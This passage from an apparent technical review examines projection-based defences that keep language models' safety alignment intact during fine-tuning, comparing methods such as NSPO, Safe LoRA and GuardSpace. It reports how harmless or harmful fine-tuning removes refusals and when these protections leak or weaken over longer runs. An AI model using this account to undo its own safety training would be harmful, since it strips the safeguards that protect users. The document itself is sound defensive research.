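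In principle, layer inputs don't have this problem, because they stay the same as long as the protection holds. NSPO, GuardSpace and Fora therefore rely on a single estimate, though the inputs can still drift when the protection is only approximate.

### Before or after the optimizer?

Even a perfect estimate of the protected directions can fail, because Adam scales each weight's update separately and can bring back part of what the projection removed. Suppose the protected gradient is (2, −1) and the projected gradient is (1, 2), which is at right angles to it. If the first weight's recent gradients were ten times as large as the second's, Adam divides the first entry by ten times as much, and the step points along −(0.1, 2). The inner product of (0.1, 2) with the protected gradient is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, so the step raises the protected loss.

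The leak depends on how unevenly Adam scales the weights, and is zero if it scales them all equally. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), where the same problem arises in shrinking models to a fixed size, bounds the leak by the product of the two vectors' lengths and the largest deviation of any scaling factor from the average factor. In the example, the factors are 0.1 and 1, so their average is 0.55 and the largest deviation is 0.45. Both vectors have length √5, so the bound is 5 × 0.45 = 2.25, while the actual leak is 1.8.

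OGPSA, NSPO and SafeGrad project the gradient before it reaches the optimizer, while Adam-NSCL projects the optimizer's output. Fora, NB-LoRA and GuardSpace build the constraint into the update itself. AdamW's weight decay is not projected, but at NSPO's settings it shrinks each weight by only one part in 100 million per step.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *UP-MOPD*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a medical teacher on medical questions and a general teacher on mathematics. One version corrected the combined gradient whenever it conflicted with either subject's gradient. The other let AdamW compute its step from the original gradient, then made the smallest correction to that step that kept both losses from rising, to first order.

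Checking the gradient and checking AdamW's step gave different results on 9.99% of the 1,391 training steps that included both subjects. In 1.65% of steps, the gradient looked safe but AdamW's step would have raised one of the losses. In 8.34%, the gradient looked harmful but the step was safe. So in this run, the errors from projecting first were mostly unnecessary corrections rather than missed harm. However, these checks used the uncorrected gradient, so they don't show how often AdamW would turn an already projected gradient into a harmful step.

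The model averaged 59.13 over eight tests without projection, 59.00 with projection before the optimizer and 60.03 with projection after it. About two thirds of the difference between projecting before and after comes from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. Projecting after the optimizer also did better in a second experiment, by 32.67 to 31.63, with a 3-billion-parameter model and teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. This evidence is modest, but together with the algebra and the forgetting that Hu and colleagues measured under Adam, it makes projecting after the optimizer the better default.

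### Time and memory

The costs are hard to compare across methods because each group measured something different. GB-hours are the memory used multiplied by the time.

| Method | Measure | No protection | With projection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA, SFT | Total time | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 56 min | 4 h 05 min (replay) |
| NSPO, Llama3-8B | Seconds per step | 81 | 85 | 108 (GRPO with KL) |
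| NSPO, Llama3-8B | Memory (GB) | 68.7 | 72.1 | 70.5 (GRPO with KL) |
| NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Seconds per step | 94 | 102 | 129 (GRPO with KL) |
| NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Memory (GB) | 69.0 | 72.1 | 68.7 (GRPO with KL) |
| SafeGrad, SFT loss | GB-hours | 7.32 | 14.43 | 18.31 (Lisa) |
| SafeGrad, KL loss | GB-hours | 7.32 | 27.71 | 18.31 (Lisa) |

OGPSA made training 61% longer, though it processed only 11% more text (4.39 million tokens instead of 3.97 million). Most of the extra time must therefore come from something other than processing the reference examples, perhaps handling gradients as large as the whole model across several GPUs. Storing two such gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 28 GB at two bytes per number. Replay took even longer because it processed 25.21 million tokens.

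NSPO's projection adds much less time, 5% per step on Llama and 8% on Qwen. NSPO is faster than standard GRPO only because it drops the KL penalty, which requires running a second model. These measured times are better evidence than Niu and colleagues' argument that the projection's overhead is negligible because texts usually have far more tokens than a layer has inputs. That condition doesn't hold in their experiments, which capped the length at 512 tokens.

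SafeGrad's overhead comes mainly from computing an extra safety gradient at every step and, with the KL loss, from running the original model as a reference. The SFT version halves this overhead but protects safety less well. Since SafeGrad trains with LoRA, a developer could switch the adapter off to get the original model's predictions without storing a second model.

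## Do safety and usefulness occupy separate directions?

Projection avoids a trade-off between keeping one behaviour and learning another only if the two depend on different directions. Researchers disagree about whether safety and usefulness do.

### The main test

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (presented at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own directions in three Qwen2.5 and two Llama models. As in Safe LoRA, they started with the weight difference between an aligned model and its base model. For each weight matrix, they took the strongest output directions of that difference as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions.

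They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers. Using the projector P onto the candidate subspace, they split each fine-tuning update Δ into the part inside the subspace, PΔ, and the part outside it, Δ − PΔ. They added each part separately to the aligned model and tested the result on GSM8K math problems and AdvBench's harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to the harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same weight difference and the top directions of a random matrix.

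Their first measure is the energy-kept ratio, the share of an update's squared length that lies inside the subspace:

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

A subspace unrelated to an update keeps a share of the update's energy proportional to the subspace's number of dimensions. Ponkshe and colleagues found this pattern for both math and harmful updates, and the share was about the same for the alignment directions as for the controls. This is a problem for Safe LoRA, which treats a low cosine between an update and its projection as a warning sign. With a true projector, the share of energy kept is the square of that cosine, so the cosine would not have distinguished harmful updates from useful ones.

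The choice of directions affected behaviour. The table shows results from keeping either the strongest half or a random half of the directions in the same weight difference. The math columns come from models trained on math, and the harmfulness columns from models trained on harmful answers.

| Model | Math (%), before | Full update | Strongest half | Random half | Harmfulness, before | Full update | Strongest half | Random half |
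|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 36 | 25 | 23 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

On average, the strongest half of the alignment directions preserved 47% of the gain in mathematics and 54% of the added harmfulness, while the random half preserved about a third of each. The strongest directions therefore make an update more effective whether it teaches mathematics or harmful behaviour. On Llama-2-7B, the strongest half preserved 52% of the added harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half, but the difference in mathematics was only one point.

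Comparisons with the full update are less reliable. Keeping 99% of the directions lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness from 3.41 to 3.15, though it should have changed almost nothing. This is probably because some of the model's matrices have 11,008 outputs but only 4,096 inputs. Their weight difference therefore has at most 4,096 output directions, and projecting an update onto all of them can still discard much of it.

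In the removal experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues deleted the strongest alignment directions from the updates trained on the mixture. They report that mathematics performance fell faster than when they deleted random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. So deleting the alignment directions reduced usefulness more, with no extra gain in safety. Their plots support this, but the accompanying tables don't help to check it, because the captions describe the experiment in which directions are kept. The scores in the tables fit that description, since they rise as the number of directions grows.

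### Do harmful updates resemble alignment updates?

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest number of top directions that account for a chosen share of its squared length. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold two such sets as orthonormal columns, with k₁ and k₂ columns, then

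overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, which equals the average for random planes in four dimensions but is 25 times that average in 100 dimensions.

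If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should both change it, in opposite directions. All the overlaps were above chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the math and harmful updates overlapped most. This could partly be because both runs started from the same model and used the same settings.

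The comparison with the safety-tuned models avoids that objection, because the math update overlapped most with the safety update there. But the safety tuning was weak, so its updates are poorly suited to finding a safety subspace. The two safety-tuned Llama models scored 3.41 and 3.54 for harmfulness, while the developers' aligned versions scored 2.80 and 1.74.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found the main results in a Llama model they had safety-tuned with DPO, and in a Qwen model when they projected one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, projection barely changed MMLU scores or refusals of harmless prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the results.

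### A small region that safety depends on

Earlier work had found a part of the model that matters much more for safety than for other abilities. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat by the size of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights once for refusals and once for ordinary instructions, then selected those that ranked high only for refusals. Setting these selected weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, made nearly all harmful requests succeed, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

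Their result with directions was cleaner. They found the main directions of each layer's outputs on refusals, then removed only the part of those directions at right angles to the main directions for ordinary instructions. When they used six safety directions and protected 96 directions for ordinary instructions, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded and general accuracy was still 58%.

Subtracting the useful directions first was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important safety direction without this step, general accuracy fell to 38%. The need for subtraction largely reconciles their findings with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Suppose usefulness has gradient (3, 0) and safety has gradient (3, 1). The two look almost inseparable because their squared cosine is 0.9, but a step along the second weight changes only safety. A method that looks for the largest directions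 finds the part they share, and subtracting the useful directions first leaves the part that affects only safety.

The same distinction applies to layer outputs and other internal states. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts share many dominant directions there too. But Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of single attention heads, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. A classifier can use a small, consistent difference even if it contributes little to the total variation.

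Freezing the weights that safety depends on does not necessarily preserve safety. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most relevant to safety and fine-tuned the rest on 50 Alpaca examples. With two thirds of all weights frozen, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 91% when none were frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

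Freezing may work better in different coordinates. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) rewrite each weight matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts and refusals. They freeze only the entries of WU with the largest safety gradients. Freezing a whole column would instead fix the layer's response to one input direction, as GPM's projection does.

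When a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with 10% of the entries frozen in coordinates based on directions taken from layer inputs, its average score for unsafe behaviour was 14.67. In the original coordinates, the score was 33.95 with 10% frozen and 18.43 with 50% frozen. With nothing frozen, it was 53.84. So safety can look scattered across individual weights and still be fairly concentrated in directions taken from layer inputs.

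The choice of safety examples also affects which weights appear important. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search of Wei and colleagues with ten different datasets. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, between 29% and 42% of the weights selected at least once were selected all ten times. This fell to between 17% and 24% after they excluded weights important for ordinary instructions. They conclude that current methods can't identify a stable safety region. That seems a little too pessimistic, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common. The results fit a stable core of weights plus others that depend on the data.

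### Does LoRA put safety in an orthogonal subspace?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of separation in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained models to refuse about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, without any general data. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training all the weights lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 18.30% to 0.05%, but also lowered accuracy on 500 competition math problems from 45.8% to 32.6%. LoRA lowered attack success to 0.45% and kept math accuracy at 45.6%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although attack success was 7.80% with LoRA, compared with 0.05% with full training.

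To explain this, Mou and colleagues compared the top eight input directions of each safety update with the top eight of the original weight matrix. They measured overlap as the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. For the five matrices with the most overlap, the overlap was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full training.

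LoRA's safety updates seem to overlap with the strongest original directions about as much as random updates would, which makes their near-orthogonality less remarkable. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices of the kinds examined, which gives about 14,000 pairs of directions, and the largest inner product among that many random pairs would be about 0.06. Safety updates from full training clearly overlap more than random updates would.

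Their measurements also don't establish the assumption behind their theoretical argument, that the safety update responds only to inputs the original matrix ignores. A large weight matrix usually responds at least slightly to inputs in every direction, so showing that the update is nearly at right angles to the top eight directions leaves thousands of others unchecked. The Fora experiments showed that the strongest directions of the weights are not necessarily the ones a skill uses.

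This measurement therefore doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared safety updates with updates that teach mathematics. Mou and colleagues found more direct evidence in the models' internal states. Compared with full training, LoRA changed these states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts, even though it changed most layers' weights more. They also trained LoRA on finance and on code, and LoRA trained on safety damaged general ability the least. These results suggest that a model can learn to refuse without changing its other behaviour much.

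LoRA doesn't guarantee such a result. It did far more damage than full training in the OGPSA experiments, where it used a much higher learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA with a width of one could make a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model safe while largely preserving its reasoning. But LoRA lost its advantage when they applied it to an instruction-tuned model. Their theory predicts more damage when the skill to be kept uses few dimensions, and they suggest that instruction following does. The models that Mou and colleagues trained successfully were also instruction-tuned, so this can't be the whole explanation.

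Learning to refuse may need only a few directions, which would also fit SPF's finding that safety gradients have low rank. But those directions are not necessarily separate from the ones other skills use, since another skill can depend heavily on even a single safety direction.

### Keep the safety directions or remove them?

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies inside its safety subspace, and CSULoRA and AsFT favour that part. SaLoRA, GuardSpace and SPF instead remove or block changes inside their safety subspaces. All six papers report that their methods make fine-tuning safer.

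Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested Safe LoRA and SaLoRA on the same data, and neither worked on both models. Safe LoRA failed on Llama-3.2-3B but worked well on Gemma-3-4B. Compared with plain LoRA, SaLoRA lowered the attack success rate by 20 percentage points on Llama, to 40.58%, but raised it by 6 points on Gemma, to 54.62%. They used default settings for both methods, so better tuning might change which one does better.

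The two groups don't contradict each other if they use different subspaces. Safe LoRA takes its directions from weight differences, and SaLoRA takes them from layer outputs on harmful prompts. Suppose a layer has three output directions, alignment changed the first two, and refusals depend on the third. Keeping only the first two is then the same as removing the third. This exact case is unlikely, because alignment should change the directions that refusals depend on, but the two subspaces could still differ a lot.

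Any projection also makes an update shorter, which can improve safety regardless of which directions are removed. After training on the mixture, Llama-2-7B scored 30% in mathematics and 3.08 for harmfulness, up from 20% and 1.74. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update inside a large random subspace, the scores were 27% and 2.38. This removed about half of the added harm and less than a third of the gain in mathematics, without using any information about safety. On the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, however, the same method removed a larger share of the gain in mathematics than of the added harm.

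Shrinkage is a plausible explanation for Safe LoRA's results, because its fast formula probably removes nearly all of any update it is applied to. It is a less plausible explanation for the results of Li and colleagues' SaLoRA, which blocks 32 output directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, that would remove only 0.8% of a random update's squared length.

The third possibility is that the choice of layers explains most of the safety improvement, as it may have when Safe LoRA projected only a few matrices. If the updates to those matrices caused most of the harm, then keeping only part of them, removing a different part or deleting them altogether could all improve safety.

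To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one update on a mixture of useful and harmful data and apply both rules to both subspaces. They would also need versions of the update simply scaled down to the same length, and versions with the selected matrices' updates set to zero.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Different subspaces | Keeping the weight-difference directions and removing the refusal directions both beat scaling down, while the opposite choices do worse |
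| Shrinkage | Scaling down works as well as either projection |
| Choice of layers | Setting the selected updates to zero works as well as projecting them, while projecting randomly chosen layers works less well |

Ponkshe and colleagues have already done part of this. They controlled for shrinkage by using random subspaces that kept about as much of an update's squared length as the alignment directions did. In all five models, keeping the strongest half of the alignment directions left more of the harm than keeping a random half. This is evidence against the idea that an update is safer because it lies along the weight difference, and it makes shrinkage or the choice of layers a more likely explanation for Safe LoRA's success.

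Neither rule considers the sign of a change inside the subspace. It makes sense to keep a change that strengthens safety and remove one that weakens it, and SafeGrad's conflict check does distinguish the two.

### Which methods does the negative result reach?

The result applies most directly to Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which correct a finished update using directions from a weight difference. It also weakens the case for AsFT's directions, but less directly. AsFT applies its penalty during training, so the model may still learn the task in a way the penalty allows.

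Ponkshe and colleagues conclude more broadly that defences based on linear subspaces can't suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. GuardSpace is a counterexample. When Zhang and colleagues added its projector during training, nearly all the harm disappeared and math accuracy barely changed. The projector's subspace comes from layer inputs on harmful prompts, a kind of projection that Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test. Their finding that harmful and useful prompts share dominant internal directions suggests that such a constraint could still reduce performance on some other tasks.

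OGPSA, SafeGrad and SPF are also less exposed to this problem, because they use gradients at or near the current weights. Their first-order protection requires only that each step be perpendicular to the protected gradient, not that safety have a fixed subspace of its own. When the gradients overlap, projection removes more of the update, but a perpendicular step is still possible. The conflicts measured for SafeGrad were mild enough that projection removed little. Two updates can share many dominant directions over a whole training run and still have nearly perpendicular gradients at a particular step.

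## Does a projection applied at each step hold over a whole training run?

A small step at right angles to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss almost unchanged, but a training run has hundreds of steps, and small errors can add up. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature makes them add up systematically, so projection gives only temporary protection. Their mathematics describes a real danger, but they analyse training without projection, so their conclusion about projection doesn't follow.

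### How curvature bends the path

The argument uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. Let q be the gradient of the log-probability of one answer to one prompt. F is the average of qqᵀ over prompts and over answers sampled from the model. After a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new answer distributions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. An eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue is therefore a direction in which even a small weight change alters the answers.

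If safety depends on only d of a model's n weight directions, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in them. This makes harmless fine-tuning look safe. Springer and colleagues reply that real updates aren't random and that a right angle at the start needn't last. Let g be the task gradient at the start, H the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

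- Sensitivity is concentrated. The d-th largest eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
- The task gradient starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature then turns the path towards them, with ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps. Early in training the total weight change is

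Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The −tg term stays almost outside the sensitive directions, but the curvature term enters them. One theorem says how fast this happens, and another says what it costs in safety:

‖F^½PΔ‖ ≥ γt²/2 − εt − O(t³)

increase in safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½PΔ‖² − O(‖Δ‖³)

O(t³) stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. Substituting the leading term of the first line into the second gives γ²t⁴/8, which is the fourth-power law.

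A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the task loss be −x − cxy and the safety loss (k/2)y², and start both weights at zero. The task gradient is (−1 − cy, −cx), which is (−1, 0) at the start and so at right angles to y, the only weight that matters for safety. Training raises x at a rate of 1 + cy and y at a rate of cx. Early on x is close to t, so y is close to ct²/2, and the safety loss is

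(k/2)(ct²/2)² = kc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The two theorems as stated don't prove the fourth-power bound in general. Since ‖Δ‖ grows in proportion to t, the leftover term in the safety theorem can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The bound holds in the example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic.

Under a fourth-power law, damage also grows slowly at first. If a task conflicts with safety from the first step, the damage is proportional to t², which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. The fourth-power law is therefore an odd explanation for the fastest failures that Springer and colleagues cite, in which refusals dropped within five training steps.

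### What their experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using LoRA and full training. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the models' answers to AdvBench's 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Full training, Qwen3-1.7B | Full training, Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
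| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K math, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to do harm | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

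They also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each finished weight change. With full training, the score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary data, but it didn't clearly distinguish the harmful Alpaca selection. With LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness well. The math examples on Qwen don't seem to fit either. They did almost as much harm as bad advice, yet Springer and colleagues describe the overlap for ordinary data as low. The score also grows with the squared length of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights further can score higher whatever the direction.

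The experiments only partly support the first condition. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. With one gradient per answer, the estimate of F has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of the concentration results from the sample size. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is more informative.

The paper doesn't report the starting angle between the task gradient and the sensitive directions, or track harm over time to check the fourth-power relationship. According to the paper, the curvature term takes too much compute to calculate. The experiments didn't include a model trained with projection, so the data can't show that projection fails.

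### Projection in the same example

Springer and colleagues name GuardSpace as an example of a defence that works only for a while. But in the two-weight model, removing the y-component at every step also removes the part that curvature adds later, so y doesn't drift from zero however long training lasts. The projection raises the task loss only slightly, from −0.44 to −0.40 at t = 0.4 with c = 1.

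The objection does apply when someone checks for orthogonality only at the start of training. Guo and colleagues did this with Alpaca examples, which showed little conflict at first but still broke the model's safety. Their result doesn't count against a projection applied at every step.

Projection can also fail if the sensitive direction changes as the weights change. Suppose the safety loss is 4(y + x²/2)² instead of 4y². At the start, y is the only sensitive direction. Once x has grown, y must fall to keep the safety loss at zero, so a projector that holds y at zero increases the loss. The table uses c = 1.

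| Safety loss | Projection | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4y² | None | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.026 |
| 4y² | Fixed at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(y + x²/2)² | None | 0.0004 | 0.0065 | 0.11 |
| 4(y + x²/2)² | Fixed at the start | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.026 |
| 4(y + x²/2)² | Updated continuously | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed projector removes about three quarters of the damage, but the rest still grows with the fourth power of time. Updating the projector removes the rest too, except for an error that shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

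An incomplete estimate has a similar effect. If safety also depends on a third weight z, and the task loss contains −xz, blocking only y lets z drift as y did before.

Springer and colleagues' data don't directly support a turning subspace or an incomplete estimate. Their appendix treats turning of the sensitive directions only as a correction that weakens the lower bound on the drift, and they don't measure the turning. They also find that few directions matter, which if anything suggests that a complete estimate is easier to get. Nothing in their runs enforced the right angle after the start, so the runs fit the case where it isn't enforced. In an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, make the narrower claim that "static first-order protection can fail", which the two-weight example supports.

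*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) gives some evidence that directions turn during training. It finds that the direction in a model's internal states associated with refusing drifts from its starting position during fine-tuning, and it proposes a penalty to hold that direction in place. Because this direction belongs to internal states rather than weights, the finding doesn't show how fast a weight projector goes out of date. By contrast, *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) hypothesizes that fine-tuning undoes earlier training along a persistent direction set early in the model's history. A fixed projector would block a persistent direction more easily than a direction that turns.

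The risk that protection weakens over a training run differs between methods. Sun and colleagues say that OGPSA's steps stay at right angles to the protected gradients only "up to refresh lag and stochastic gradient noise". In their SFT runs, projection gave almost no benefit when those gradients were computed only at the start.

Methods based on layer inputs are more reliable over a whole run, because an exact null-space constraint on every matrix that changes holds regardless of curvature. They can still fail if the estimate of the input space is incomplete, either because some prompts are unlike the sample or because a cutoff treats some directions as unimportant.

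### Tests over longer runs

GuardSpace provides the most direct test because its projector stays fixed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with and without the projector. After each epoch, or pass through the data, they measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The rate stayed close to its lowest level for all eight epochs with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it. This contradicts the claim that curvature must soon make a fixed projector ineffective, at least for one model and a run of this length.

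Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, raise a different objection to fixed projectors. If a layer's weights change from W to W + ΔW and its input from h to h + Δh, the output before the activation function changes by approximately

WΔh + ΔWh

A null-space projector sets ΔWh, the effect of the weight change on a layer's original inputs, to zero, but it doesn't constrain WΔh, the effect of a change in those inputs. Peng and colleagues conclude that constraining weights alone can't preserve safety. This objection applies only to methods that let some matrices change freely, because a layer's inputs on the sampled prompts can't shift if the earlier matrices are projected too.

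Their own projector covers only the last matrix in each feed-forward block, where leaks are more likely, so they also penalize changes to internal features linked to refusals. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a small number of active features.

On Llama-2-7B, the combined method had an average harmful score of 10.81 across film reviews, news topics and mathematics, compared with 52.45 for plain fine-tuning and 18.88 for AsFT. It had lower harmful scores than either part alone on all four models, at every number of epochs tested. The projector alone beat most other defences.

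The combined protection weakened with a higher learning rate and with more harmful data. In one experiment, raising the learning rate to 0.0001 increased its harmful score from 35 to 68, while the score for plain fine-tuning rose from 53 to 80. An exact constraint on every layer would keep the outputs on the sampled prompts fixed at any learning rate, so the increase is evidence of leakage, although it doesn't show whether curvature caused it. The combined protection's score also rose from 10.50 to 30.78 as the share of harmful data grew from 5% to 50%.

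Short tests of other restrictions on training can also be misleading. LoRA seemed to protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when Guo and colleagues trained it on 100 Alpaca examples, but with 5,000 the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 44.8%. MMLU fell by only about three points between the two runs, so general ability was a poor indicator of the loss of safety. Over five epochs, the larger run processed 25,000 examples, counting repeats. If GuardSpace's eight-epoch test used the usual 1,000 examples, it processed only 8,000, so GuardSpace still needs a longer test.

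### Where harmless training does its damage

Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to a change in the model's last layers. In their account, the model still detects that a request is harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse.

They estimated F separately for refusals and for SciQ, a set of science questions. Before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for SciQ. The larger share for refusals supports the idea that safety depends on few directions, and the science questions provide a control that Springer and colleagues' estimate lacked.

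The sizes of the eigenvalues make the account of sharp curvature more complicated. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so the safer model was much less sensitive by this measure. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then made the last matrix in the final feed-forward block 11.2 times as sensitive for refusals. In a similar test for science questions, sensitivity rose by a factor of only 1.2.

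The measurement may explain part of this. Guo and colleagues used the gradients of fixed refusals, which become small once the model gives those refusals with high probability, and they drew the examples from the safety training data. Low sensitivity may therefore partly mean that the model had learned these answers well. The later increase could also be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause, though this doesn't easily explain why the middle layers became even less sensitive. A larger eigenvalue also doesn't show that the sensitive direction changed.

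To test the cause, Guo and colleagues copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. But this state almost completely determines the first word, so a result close to 100% was nearly guaranteed wherever the damage occurred.

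The intermediate layers were more informative. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance words grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the answer with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. This fits the idea that the model still recognizes harmful requests, although most language models would probably continue an apology with a refusal anyway.

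If the last feed-forward matrices cause much of the failure, protecting them should give a large share of the benefit. Peng and colleagues' results fit this, since their projector acts on the same kind of matrix. A direct test would compare projecting gradients only in the last few layers with projecting them only in the earlier ones.

### Guard models

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned the guard models with LoRA on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero.

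They address this with a penalty instead of a projection. Before training, they find 32 directions in each selected layer's internal states that capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. During training, they penalize movement along these directions and strengthen the penalty when its gradient conflicts with the task gradient. The directions stay fixed, but their weights in the penalty change every 50 steps, or about three times in a run of this length.

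Hossain and colleagues call these weights Fisher information, but they compute them from the average squared size of the internal state along each direction. That measures how active a direction is, whereas Fisher information is computed from gradients and measures how much a change along that direction affects the answers.

| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
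| Granite Guardian, refusals (%) | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| LlamaGuard, refusals (%) | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| WildGuard, refusals (%) | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| WildGuard, attack success (%) | 9.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 |

The refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, so Granite Guardian's recovery was from 0 refusals to 15. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which works poorly for guard models because they are built to classify requests. By this measure, the original LlamaGuard refused only 5% of the harmful prompts, and 90% of its outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. The attack success rates for WildGuard, which come from four benchmarks, are better evidence that the penalty helped.

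Granite Guardian's collapse may not be typical. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, and so was the similarity between its new and original states. A numerical failure could explain both values, since a layer that returned zeros for every prompt would produce them. The other two models kept 72% and 81% of their original distance after the same training.

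The penalty also barely reduced the movement of WildGuard's internal states along the protected directions, from 17.21 without it to 17.17 with it. Attack success still fell below the original model's rate, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to a clearer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Because the movement hardly changed, this result can't show that a fixed set of directions stays valid throughout training.

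## Does projection retain more than simpler methods do?

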